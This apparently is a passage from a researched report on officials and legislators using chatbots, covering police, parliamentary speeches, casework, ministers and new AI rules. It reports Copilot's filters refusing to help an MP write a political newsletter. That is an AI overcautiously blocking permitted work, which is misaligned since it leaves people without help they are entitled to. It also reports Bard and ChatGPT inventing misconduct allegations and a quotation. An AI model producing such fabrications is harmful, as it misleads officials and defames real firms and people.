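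In practice the department would probably assume that the signature took the letter outside these rules, so it would never tell Maria. She cannot know whether the officer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on her claim. Her rights therefore depend heavily on the record that the ICO wants organisations to keep. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

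### The Derbyshire detective and the data typed into Copilot

The officer may also have broken the rules simply by giving the chatbot Maria's bank statements. Detectives handle far more sensitive material, and one is now under investigation over what they allegedly typed into Copilot.

The detective is a senior officer in Derbyshire, in central England. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the force reviewed the officer's use of AI and referred the matter to the police watchdog, the IOPC, on 23 June 2026. In August, the IOPC opened an investigation covering May 2025 to June 2026. It has served the officer with a notice of alleged gross misconduct but has made no finding.

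Some of the allegations are that the detective used Copilot to formulate policy decisions in criminal investigations, to assess and manage risk, and to justify decisions. In British policing, policy decisions are a senior detective's choices about how to run a case, such as which lines of inquiry to follow. The police have their own version of the rule on automated decisions, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which since February 2026 has used the same test of meaningful human involvement. It covers decisions that have an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious effect, on someone, so it would apply to some choices in an investigation but not to most.

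The other allegation is that the detective entered sensitive operational and personal information about cases. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The force in the Birmingham case had apparently not allowed the tool, whereas here the question is how the detective used it.

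Using a chatbot can breach confidentiality even when its answers are accurate. The detective gave Copilot case details that the force had forbidden officers to share with it. This would have been a breach even if Copilot's advice had been excellent and the detective had checked every word of it. Human control of a chatbot's output comes too late to prevent such a breach.

The harm from pasting work material into a chatbot depends on the software. A work account may keep the information within systems that the employer has contracted for, while a personal ChatGPT account hands it to an outside company. In either case, the official can face serious consequences. An employer can discipline staff for breaking its rules even if no outsider saw the material. Under British law it is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls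 it, though nobody has publicly accused the detective of that offence.

The cases may suffer too. Police in England must keep material that may be relevant to an investigation, and prosecutors must give the defence anything that might reasonably undermine their case. If the detective did ask Copilot to justify decisions, defence lawyers will want to see the chat history and find out whether the justification came before or after the decision.

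## Legislators' speeches, letters and evidence

A legislator usually has no department to check a draft and no manager to approve it, so a chatbot's text can enter the official record unchecked. On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick, Canada, warned in a debate on Bill 46 that when governments create advocacy offices, citizens come to expect more than those offices have the power to deliver. He then read out a chatbot's note to him that he had left in his script. "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", he said, adding that it would read like a legislative speech rather than a series of short points. Beschizza (2026) quotes the passage in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*.

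He carried on, and six minutes later he read out a second note, offering a "more developed and flowing version" of a section. Seven minutes after that he began a third, "This section adds roughly", then stopped and said "excuse me". These times come from *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern* (Gillham, 2026). The speech lasted 34 minutes and ended less than half a minute after the third note, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607*.

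Oliver was reading the chatbot's replies, though he and much of the press called these passages "AI prompts", a term for what the user types. The phrases "more developed" and "adds roughly" suggest that he had asked for a longer speech and the chatbot was telling him how much it had added. Debating time was about to become scarce. The Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Journal of Assembly* (2026) records notice of a motion, due that same day, to allow 42 hours in total for all stages of 11 bills, including the one he was discussing. Megan Mitton, a Green member, later complained that the length of his speech had kept the Assembly from more important work.

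The speech seems to have attracted little attention for six weeks. Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) describes how a clip then spread from Reddit to other social media. By the end of July, the national press was covering the story. On 5 August, CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reported that Oliver had confirmed using AI.

Oliver said in a statement that he had "employed AI to help prepare speaking notes", and that when he printed the final version, "AI prompts were not removed". *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar, points out that this sentence omits who failed to remove them. The interim party leader, Glen Savoie, said, "Look, we're all human", and added that Oliver had made a mistake and understood that members' own voices should be heard in the legislature. Mitton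 objected that voters had not elected members to have AI write 40-minute speeches for them.

Oliver has been ridiculed, but neither the Assembly nor the party seems to have penalised him so far. His constituents can do so at the next provincial election, due in 2028. Nobody has pointed to a false statement in the speech, so this case is much less serious than the police report in Birmingham. But it is hard to imagine anyone having more control over a chatbot's output. None of the words had any effect until Oliver said them aloud, and he still didn't notice what he was saying until the third note.

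### Other members' speeches

Oliver may not have been using AI more than his colleagues. Gillham runs Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, and he ran the software on the Assembly's official record. It flagged 499 of the 2,181 English contributions of more than 100 words made in the year to 13 May 2026, or 23 per cent. It flagged nine of Oliver's 34, or 26.5 per cent. The average for the 28 members who spoke most often was 26.1 per cent, and 12 of them had higher rates than Oliver.

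The company benefits if people believe AI text is widespread, and a flag does not prove that a chatbot wrote something. The software flagged 59 per cent of condolences and congratulations, which may mean that members use chatbots to write them, or that such messages were written in stock phrases long before chatbots existed. The comparison between members is more useful than the overall level, because a detector that flags too much will tend to do so for everyone. That comparison suggests that Oliver differed from other members mainly in reading the evidence of AI use aloud.

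The British Labour MP Mike Reader and his staff play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for colleagues who open with "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* found "I rise to speak" 601 times in the parliamentary record for roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same part of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 figure is low partly because Parliament closed for a general election. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may have picked up the formal phrase from each other. A rise to more than two and a half times the 2023 figure is still hard to explain without chatbots, but the count doesn't identify which speeches came from one.

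An accusation against one member is therefore difficult to settle. Northern Ireland's education minister called it a "cheap shot" when a political opponent suggested that AI had written a speech of his, and his department said it could confirm that AI had not, according to Echo Live's *Stormont education minister dismisses AI speech accusation as ‘cheap shot’*. Speakers have no easy way to prove such a denial even when it is true, and a false one is unlikely to be exposed unless the speaker leaves the chatbot's notes in, as Oliver did.

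Some members have avoided the problem by disclosing that they used AI. In 2022 Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, gave what PoliticsHome calls the first AI-written speech in Parliament. CTV News' *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* reported that Frédéric Beauchemin, an opposition member, told the minister that ChatGPT had drafted the question he was asking. Both men used AI to make a point about AI, so disclosure did them no harm. A member who uses it because they are short of time and staff has less reason to mention it.

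### Five hundred emails a week

Speeches are a small part of most members' writing. In the summer of 2025, Reader, the MP for Northampton South, was working on a train to London when someone behind him photographed his screen and sent the pictures to national newspapers. The pictures showed the software MPs use to manage constituents' cases, alongside ChatGPT, which he was using to refine a reply.

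He defended himself in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*. He gets more than 500 emails a week, ranging from template messages organised by charities to complicated legal problems. He thinks MPs should use chatbots to draft replies as long as there are safeguards and "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". He says his office uses a closed system that feeds nothing back into the model behind ChatGPT, and that someone checks, edits and personalises every reply. He adds that the chatbot's instructions set out his policies and the positions he won't take.

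Reader's best argument is that some MPs' staff already draft every email and send it as if the MP had written it. Constituents have been getting letters written by staff for decades, and few seem to mind. But a caseworker can ring the constituent, remember the case next month and explain the advice to the MP if it turns out to be wrong.

His other condition is demanding, because checking 500 replies a week at three minutes each would take 25 hours. The real figure is probably lower, since one checked reply can answer hundreds of identical campaign emails. But a reply about an eviction or a visa can take much longer to check, and a mistake in it can do far more harm.

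The Labour MP Charlotte Nichols told PoliticsHome she would not use AI for casework because of data protection law, and said having staff check everything a chatbot produced "sounds like more work, not less". She would consider using it for press releases. She thinks MPs are tempted by AI because the public expects too much of them and their offices are too small. Noah Law, another Labour MP, uses ChatGPT for research but finds that the extra checking can cancel out the time saved. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty objected on principle, saying MPs should no more give casework to AI than to an overseas call centre.

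Terry Jermy, the Labour MP for South West Norfolk, made the most practical case against it. He wrote in PoliticsHome's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands* that MPs received 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s and that most now get well over 200 emails a day. That would be at least double Reader's figure, so neither should be taken as typical. Jermy employs a specialist for families of children with special educational needs, who supports parents through mediation, deals with solicitors and attends tribunal hearings. A better-drafted email replaces very little of that work. But most offices can't afford such a specialist for every subject, and a constituent with a simple question might reasonably prefer a checked chatbot reply today to a caseworker's reply in three weeks.

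The office of Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has one of the stricter rules. In PoliticsHome's *We work for the AI minister*, his senior policy adviser, Luna Mustfa, says staff use AI to produce drafts they can challenge, analyse survey comments and take meeting notes. They do not put names, addresses or casework details into a chat. They also don't use AI for personal letters to constituents, because someone who writes to their MP expects the MP, "not the office chatbot", to answer.

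In 2025 Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, launched "AI Mark", an online replica that answered questions in his voice, using his policy positions and typical casework answers. In a Commons debate that December, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he compared it to a clever voicemail system for common queries when his office was closed. PoliticsHome got it to produce some unusual responses, and he added safeguards. Sewards later wrote in PoliticsHome that useful conversation required looser limits, but even slightly looser limits raised the risk that AI Mark would write dating profiles on demand. After thousands of conversations, he restricted it to key phrases.

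Reader can check a draft before it leaves his office, but Sewards could not check AI Mark's answers before constituents heard them. Sewards could control the answers only by restricting in advance the topics AI Mark was allowed to discuss, and those restrictions left the answers with little content.

### Ministers who consult a chatbot

Ministers also use chatbots in ways that leave no trace in a speech or letter, and the British public rarely sees those chats. On 14 January 2025, someone requested the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, under the Freedom of Information Act. His department refused on 11 February (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). A request made the same day asked only for the prompts he had entered as secretary of state and ChatGPT's replies. The department released that material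 four weeks later (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

*New Scientist* had obtained the records, which were harmless. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*, reported that he had also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and that ChatGPT gave him a list of ten points. The last question comes closest to policy. Kyle's department had many people who studied that subject, and he may well have asked them too.

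The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that ministers' search histories stay private because an earlier ruling held that a search produces no new information. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a new answer, which the department then holds like any other document. A data expert told *New Scientist* that the release might set a precedent across government.

If so, the public can learn more about a minister's use of ChatGPT than about a conversation with an adviser in a corridor. That may also encourage ministers to ask more revealing questions on a personal account. The Act still covers official business done there, but the department would have to know that the account existed. The Act covers the House of Commons as an institution but not the offices of ordinary MPs, so a journalist could not use it to obtain Reader's chats.

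Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson volunteered in an interview with the business newspaper *Dagens industri*, published on 3 August 2025, that he used AI quite often for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes the questions he would ask: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, describes the backlash that followed.

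Some critics worried about what the Swedish prime minister was telling the chatbot. His spokesman replied that no information sensitive to national security went into it and that the answers served as a rough guide. Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role* (2025) quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, as saying, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." She argued that AI can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and reflects the views of the people who built it, and that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence.

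Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's advisers either, and he answers to parliament for what he does with advice from any source. His questions were also sensible, because asking for the opposite view guards against the sort of confirmation bias that misled West Midlands Police. The better criticism is that nobody outside his office can tell how much the answers influenced him. Critics did not identify any decision he had made because of them.

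Less than two weeks later, his deputy, Ebba Busch, gave them a more definite case. Busch, the leader of the Christian Democrats, had used a quotation in a speech that ChatGPT had invented and that she attributed to a real person. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) collects the Swedish coverage, including a demand for answers from a senior figure at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Busch apologised. It was simpler to hold her to account for her mistake than Kristersson for his habit, because there was a sentence to check, a person who had been misquoted and an obvious remedy.

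### What a member can be sued for

A politician who repeats an invented accusation risks a court case as well as the embarrassment that an invented quotation would cause. If a chatbot drafts a text about bad housing for a British MP and falsely states that a named local landlord has a conviction for fraud, the MP's legal position depends on where the statement appears.

If she makes the accusation in a Commons debate, parliamentary privilege protects her, as it protected the minister who gave the false bus-fares figure. This privilege comes from Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 and applies even if she knew the accusation was false. It also covers motions and written questions. The landlord can only complain to the House, which can suspend a member who misleads it on purpose. Canada's provincial assemblies have a similar privilege, so nobody could have sued Oliver for his speech, whatever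 the chatbot had put in it.

The protection covers words used in parliamentary proceedings but not their repetition elsewhere. In 1813 a court convicted the MP Thomas Creevey of libel for sending a newspaper a corrected copy of a speech he had made in the Commons. The law now generally protects a fair and accurate extract published without malice. An MP who posts a clip of her speech accusing someone may therefore be protected, but any caption she adds repeating the accusation is an ordinary publication.

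Legislators can be held liable for even a short remark outside parliament that affirms what they said inside it. A New Zealand MP, Owen Jennings, made an allegation in parliament and later told a reporter that he did not resile from it. In 2004 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held him liable for defamation because the remark had in effect repeated the allegation outside parliament. New Zealand has since changed its law to prevent such claims. In Australia, Senator David Leyonhjelm repeated in media interviews a sexual slur he had first directed at Senator Sarah Hanson-Young in the chamber, and in 2019 a court ordered him to pay her A$120,000.

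A letter about the landlord to the council or a regulator has a weaker form of protection called qualified privilege. In 1971, an English court held that it covered the MP Reginald Freeson, who had forwarded a constituent's complaint about a firm of solicitors to their professional body. An MP loses this protection if she acts with malice, which in law includes more than spite. In a 1974 case about a local councillor, the House of Lords held that someone who publishes a false statement recklessly, without considering or caring whether it is true, is treated as if they knew it was false.

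Carelessness alone is not malice. An MP who read the chatbot's draft, believed it and failed to check the conviction would probably keep her protection. It is less clear whether an MP who signed the letter unread would keep hers. She would have had no belief about the landlord, and his lawyers would argue that she did not care whether the letter was true. No court seems to have decided this point for a chatbot's draft.

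A newsletter or social media post has no special protection. The landlord would have to show that the accusation caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, which should not be difficult with an invented fraud conviction. The MP could argue that she reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but a judge would want to know what she did to verify the conviction, and relying on ChatGPT would be a poor answer. If AI Mark had made the accusation, Sewards would probably have been in the same position as Air Canada, which could not avoid responsibility for what the chatbot on its website said.

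Casework carries a different risk, because an MP can break data protection law without writing anything false. In Britain each MP, not the House of Commons, is the data controller for their constituents' cases, and personally decides how the office uses the information and answers for it to the regulator. The files often contain details of illnesses, immigration problems or criminal convictions. British law lets elected representatives handle this sensitive information when a constituent asks for help, but they must keep it secure, use no more of it than they need, and have a proper contract with any company that processes it for them.

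Reader's closed system addresses the danger that a constituent's details will end up training a future model, but it doesn't remove the other risks by itself. A caseworker who pastes the same email into a free personal account is probably breaking the rules, and the constituent can complain about the MP even if the MP never knew. Removing the constituent's name may not be enough, because a letter about a rare illness in a small village can still identify its writer. The legal risk can be smaller in other countries, such as Canada, where the federal Privacy Act does not cover MPs' offices.

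### Allegations that Google Bard made up

Parliaments also receive false statements from outside. The police officers who denied using AI gave false evidence in person, but most evidence arrives in writing, and committees publish much of it. In 2023 an Australian Senate inquiry investigated the big consultancy and accounting firms after a scandal at one of them, PwC. A group of accounting academics sent the inquiry a submission calling for tougher regulation. One of them, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, had used Google's chatbot Bard to help prepare it.

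Bard generated examples of misconduct that had not happened. As *The Guardian* reported that November, the submission accused KPMG of involvement in a wage-theft scandal at the convenience chain 7-Eleven and said several partners had resigned afterwards. It also said KPMG had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial-advice scandal, but KPMG had never been the bank's auditor. It claimed that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audits, but Deloitte had never audited Probuild. It also falsely linked Deloitte to the accounts of Patisserie Valerie, a British café chain that Deloitte had not audited either.

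Bard had wrongly linked real firms to failures they had no part in, much as Copilot later linked Maccabi Tel Aviv to another club's match. Big accounting firms do sometimes miss fraud, so readers who already thought badly of them, probably including the authors, had little reason to doubt the examples.

The firms complained to the Senate. Guthrie apologised and accepted sole responsibility for the part of the submission written with Bard, which he had only just started using. He wrote that he now realised AI could "generate authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". His co-authors apologised as well.

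Under Australian law a submission to a committee is part of parliamentary proceedings, so the firms could not sue over it. If the academics had published the same examples in a newspaper, they could have faced an expensive claim. The law protects witnesses so that they can criticise powerful organisations without fear, which this inquiry needed them to do. But people falsely accused in a submission must then rely on the committee for a remedy. The Senate's rules give them a chance to reply, which large firms with in-house lawyers can easily use, but a small company or a private citizen might never learn that the accusation was on a parliamentary website.

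The Australian Parliament can in theory imprison a witness for up to six months for knowingly giving a committee false evidence. Guthrie had been careless and quickly admitted it. Nobody suggested he had meant to deceive the senators, so the sanction in practice was publicity, as it was for the West Midlands chief constable.

Deloitte had good reason to complain in 2023. When it delivered its flawed welfare review less than two years later, it had already seen how false claims made up by a chatbot could get past a group of experts.

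### How voters judge a chatbot's reply

Reader says that almost every comment on his train photographs was positive, but people who comment on news stories are not a fair sample. Experiments give a better indication of how voters react. The best known comes from Kreps and Jakesch (2023), two researchers at Cornell University, in *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*

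The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises an experiment in which participants read a legislator's reply to a constituent. Some saw a reply drafted with AI, with or without human involvement. Others saw an ordinary reply written by a person or a generic one that would fit almost any letter. The researchers told some groups that AI had drafted the reply and told others nothing about how it was written. Participants then said how far they agreed that "the legislator can be trusted".

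Replies drafted with AI earned significantly more trust than the generic reply, particularly when a person had been involved. Kreps and Jakesch concluded that people may respond favourably to AI-generated letters with human oversight. They ran a second experiment to see how much the quality of the reply mattered, because chatbots of the time often produced poor text.

The result supports Reader's approach more than his critics might expect, but the benefit depends on what the chatbot replaces. An office that now sends everyone the same three paragraphs could probably gain trust by using a chatbot that answers the question, while an office where a caseworker writes each reply has less to gain. Participants also judged a letter about somebody else's problem. A mother whose child has no school place may feel differently if she discovers that ChatGPT wrote the sympathetic opening sentence.

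The experiment also doesn't cover what happened to Oliver, whose audience found out by accident. Catching a politician using AI could easily do more damage than being told in advance. General surveys don't fill this gap. Chalmers University of Technology cites one in which 88 per cent of Swedes were quite or very concerned that false information from AI might influence elections, but someone with that worry can still be content with a prompt, accurate reply about a bus stop. The evidence is also dated, because participants in 2023 had little experience of chatbots, whereas many voters now use one every day and recognise the style.

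Kreps and another Cornell researcher, Douglas Kriner, had also tested how legislators respond to emails written by AI. In 2020 they sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails on six political issues, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. On three issues the legislators' offices answered both kinds equally often. On the other three they answered the AI emails less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. Today's models write far better than GPT-3 and anyone can use them, so many of the 500 emails Reader receives each week may also come from chatbots, and his staff have no reliable way to tell which ones.

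## What governments and parliaments now require

Legislators and officials now have rules for handling a chatbot's draft. Nearly all of these rules require a person to stay in control and check the result. They differ much more on what people must disclose and on the consequences of ignoring them. Few would let an inquiry identify who approved a particular page.

### Which rules are in force

The newest rules come from Italy's Chamber of Deputies. On 30 July 2026 a committee of the Chamber began examining a 33-page draft of guidelines on AI for its members, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* previewed. The committee planned to adopt the guidelines in September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, but Zazoom's *Camera* (2026) reported on 2 December that it had only recently done so. By then the document had grown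 to 56 pages and gained a fifth rule, on choosing suitable tools.

The UK Parliament has had AI guidance for members of both Houses and their staff since about January 2025, when a post on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff, described it as newly created (*“You are a casework officer in an MP’s office”…*, 2025). *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* is described as "a source of advice" for those who want to use AI safely. A committee of each House has "considered" it, a weaker word than "approved".

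Any parliament can copy or change the IPU's model guidelines. Parliamentary staff from four continents wrote them with the IPU, and its *About the Guidelines* lists three people from the Italian Chamber among the contributors.

Britain relies mainly on guidance, including the ten principles for public bodies in its AI Playbook (UK Government, 2025). Italy has a statute, Law 132 of 2025, which has been in force since that October and includes a short article on AI in public administration. The EU's AI Act binds every member state, but its provisions start to apply on different dates.

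| Rules | Who is responsible | What a person must check | What people must disclose | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Chamber's guidelines | Whoever orders the use of AI (July draft) | Every output and its sources | AI-generated public content, and deepfakes | Apparently none |
| IPU guidelines | People each parliament should be able to identify | Every output, by an expert | Each parliament decides | None |
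| UK AI Playbook | "You" | High-risk decisions that AI influenced | Automated replies, and algorithmic tools used in decisions | None of its own |
| Italian Law 132 | The person who decides | Not specified | How the AI works and where the body used it | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The person or body using the AI | Nothing, but a review can remove the duty to label | AI text that informs the public | Fines, though countries can spare public bodies |
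| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's maker and the body using it | The working of high-risk systems | Use of a high-risk system, to affected workers and to people it helps make decisions about | As above |

### Who is responsible

The July draft of the Italian guidelines leaves responsibility for content with "the party ordering its use", in Il Sole 24 Ore's translation. When a deputy tells an assistant to use a chatbot, that party is clearly the deputy. If the assistant uses one without mentioning it, the phrase could mean either of them, because the deputy ordered the speech but the assistant decided to use AI. The adopted version may make this clearer. *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* (Briotti, 2026) reports that the adopted version invites each deputy to adopt an office policy for training and guiding staff. A deputy who has written such a policy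 can hardly claim that the staff alone are responsible for their use of chatbots.

The Playbook's principles are vaguer about who is responsible. All ten begin with "You", as in "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". The word seems to cover the official who types the prompt, the team that chose the software and the department that employs them, so an inquiry couldn't use it to decide which of them should have looked up the study of rural bus fares.

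Italy's law is blunter and reserves the power to make an administrative decision for a person, who may use AI for support but remains solely responsible for the decision. It doesn't require anyone to be named either, but since 1990 an older law has required public bodies to put an official in charge of each administrative procedure and give that official's name to the people affected. If nobody has been assigned, the head of the office is responsible. If Maria, the claimant whose savings a chatbot misread, had applied for her benefit in Italy, she should have been given the name of an official to ask.

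The word "solely" could be harsh on that official, though, because a head of office who chose the software and left one person to process sixty claims in an afternoon could cite the same sentence in his defence. The 1990 law also covers only administrative procedures, so it would not have identified anyone who checked the bibliography of a policy paper like South Africa's.

### What they have to check

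The Italian guidelines give the most detailed instructions. Briotti reports that they include 18 questions to ask before, during and after using AI. Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l’uso* (2026), which carries the opening of a report by the magazine *Formiche*, lists some of the errors they warn about, including nonexistent court judgments and references to superseded law. The guidelines also warn about summaries that get each fact right but leave out awkward positions. This is probably their most useful warning, because a reader can find an omission only by going back to the originals.

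The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* requires AI outputs to be "explainable and subject to expert validation", and auditors must be able to examine the whole system. An expert can validate a summary by comparing it with the documents. Explaining how a chatbot produced the summary is harder, because the chatbot's own account can't be trusted. A parliament that took the explainability rule literally could not use chatbots. The guideline covers every kind of AI, and this rule makes better sense for simpler systems, such as one that sorts petitions by fixed criteria.

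The Playbook is narrower and tells departments to ensure that people validate "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". A briefing is not itself a decision, though the minister may make one after reading it. By then, the official who knows a chatbot was used is several steps removed from the decision.

Because nobody can review each reply from a public chatbot that answers instantly, the Playbook moves human control to other stages. It says departments should test the product fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards, and let users report problems, which should trigger a human review. New York might have shut down its business chatbot within weeks, instead of after two years, if it had applied such a rule seriously.

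In March 2026 a peer asked the British government what guidance civil servants had on using AI for policy advice and official correspondence. The government referred the peer to the AI Knowledge Hub, a collection of principles and guidance launched in May 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June the minister Ian Murray answered a question about accuracy in AI-drafted advice to ministers by citing the Data and AI Ethics Framework, which offers teams detailed guidance and a self-assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). A self-assessment may help a team that is setting up a new system, but it is poorly suited to an official with a briefing due the same day.

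### Article 14: oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the most demanding standard of human control, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to assess claims to public benefits, sift job applications, evaluate evidence in criminal investigations, examine asylum claims, and help judges research and apply the law. A general chatbot that drafts speeches and briefings is not normally classed as high-risk.

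The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

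Article 26 places a matching duty on the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This is the only one of these rules that requires an organisation to give its overseers any authority, but it doesn't require the organisation to tell the public who they are.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were mostly due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

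Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a department could bring an ordinary chatbot under them by accident. If a benefits office in an EU country starts using a general chatbot to assess claims, it has arguably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Article 25 would then give the office the legal duties of the chatbot's maker. Few benefits offices could meet those duties for software they did not build and can't inspect.

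### Article 50(4): label the text or answer for it

Article 50(4) applies to ordinary chatbots and has been in force since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus kept that date for the people and bodies that use AI. It gave extra time only to makers of existing systems, for a separate duty to mark AI output in a form that computers can detect.

The rule covers anyone who uses an AI system in their work, including public authorities. If the system "generates or manipulates" a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that the text is artificial. This applies to a ministry's published report on bus fares, but not to an unpublished internal briefing or a letter to one constituent.

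Certain uses in criminal investigations are exempt. The more important exemption from labelling applies when the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Il Sole 24 Ore's summary includes only the first condition. A ministry that posts a chatbot's report unread must label it, even if the ministry accepts full responsibility for its website.

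So the law rewards a publisher for accepting responsibility, which makes some sense. A label warns readers but leaves the checking to them, whereas a publisher who reviews the text has the drafts and sources and can check it with less effort than thousands of readers. The Playbook takes a similar approach to correspondence. A reply that a chatbot sends by itself should be identified as such, but the principle that covers this doesn't mention a letter that an official has read and signed.

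But the exemption is easy to get. A "legal person" can be a company or a public body, so a ministry can hold editorial responsibility without naming an official, and most ministries would be responsible for their own publications anyway. The article also doesn't define review. If South Africa's draft AI policy had come out in an EU country after August 2026, it might well have qualified. The department was plainly its publisher, and officials, the minister's office and Cabinet had all considered the text. They had not looked up the references, but Article 50(4) does not explicitly require that.

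Readers can't tell whether a report published without a label qualifies for the exemption. The ministry may have reviewed it carefully, or it may have ignored the law and published a chatbot's report that nobody had read. To find out, a regulator would have to ask the ministry for evidence of the review, so the ministry would be wise to keep some.

It is also unclear how far the rule applies to parliaments. Suvanto and colleagues found apparently AI-generated text in Swedish motions, with no disclosure. Parliament publishes those motions, but their main purpose is to persuade other members to vote for them, so a lawyer could argue that they aren't published to inform the public. An MP's newsletter about a new hospital is more clearly published to inform the public.

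The Italian guidelines go further than the Act here. The July draft called for disclosure whenever AI had significantly affected material for external use. The adopted version, as Briotti describes it, invites deputies to declare when public content is AI-generated and always to label deepfakes. A deputy who has carefully reviewed an AI-drafted newsletter may have no legal duty to label it, but the guidelines still encourage labelling.

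### What happens to someone who breaks the rules

The AI Act is the only one of these rules that carries its own fines. A breach of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry that omits a required label might not be fined at all. Fines for the EU's own bodies have a separate limit of €750,000. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency that published faulty footnotes, could in theory receive such a fine if it published a chatbot's text without reviewing or labelling it.

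The Chamber's guidelines are more accurately described as recommendations, as the news site Open called them in the extract carried by Zazoom's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l’Ai* (2026). Some Italian headlines and summaries presented them as bans on invented quotations and unlabelled deepfakes. But a committee that oversees parliamentary documentation would have trouble punishing deputies, because the constitution protects their freedom to exercise their mandate.

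In Britain the consequences come from older rules that apply whether or not a chatbot was involved. A department can discipline an official who breaks its policy on AI, and the data protection regulator can act against an MP who mishandles a constituent's file. Under the Ministerial Code, the minister must correct the record about the invented study, and the Prime Minister expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign.

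### Westminster's Copilot trials

The rules for users mostly focus on the risks from what people type into a chatbot or copy out of it. The UK Parliament's trials of Copilot ran into a different problem. Copilot Chat, the basic version, is available to everyone with a parliamentary account, according to an April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). The full version can also search documents that its user has permission to open.

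Late in the trials, Davies reports, staff found a problem with how Copilot uses document-sharing links. If a clerk shared a folder too widely in 2021 and then forgot about it, this may do no harm for years because nobody else knows the folder is there, but Copilot can find it as soon as someone asks a relevant question. Officials paused the full rollout while they checked old permissions, so that Copilot would not bring up privileged parliamentary material, such as a committee's unpublished draft report. Leaking such a draft can be a contempt of Parliament.

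Only someone with authority over the whole system could prevent Copilot from showing users material they were not supposed to see, by holding back the rollout. Telling users to check its answers would not have solved the problem, because even a user who verified every word would already have read the material. Davies expected further decisions later in 2026.

Microsoft's safety filters caused another problem. They block requests that look like political advocacy or an attempt to influence an election, and Copilot refused to help one MP write a newsletter. The filters are meant to limit misinformation, but political advocacy is a large part of an MP's job, and Parliament's digital staff have had to raise this with Microsoft.

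Parliament also tried four Copilot agents, each set up for one task. The agent that answered staff questions about the employment handbook worked well, and a person validated its answers. In the contact centre, the standard Copilot inexplicably began replying in French, and a purpose-built agent did better. The agent meant to sort an MP's emails never went live because it was too costly and complex, and staff are rebuilding it with cheaper software.

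Davies thinks parliaments often fail to agree on what such projects achieved because the digital staff and the users describe them differently. She has drafted questions for both sides to answer at the start, including who will lead the project on each side and how they will escalate problems. The answers would show who was responsible for introducing a tool, but not who had approved a particular page it wrote.

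### One briefing under all the rules

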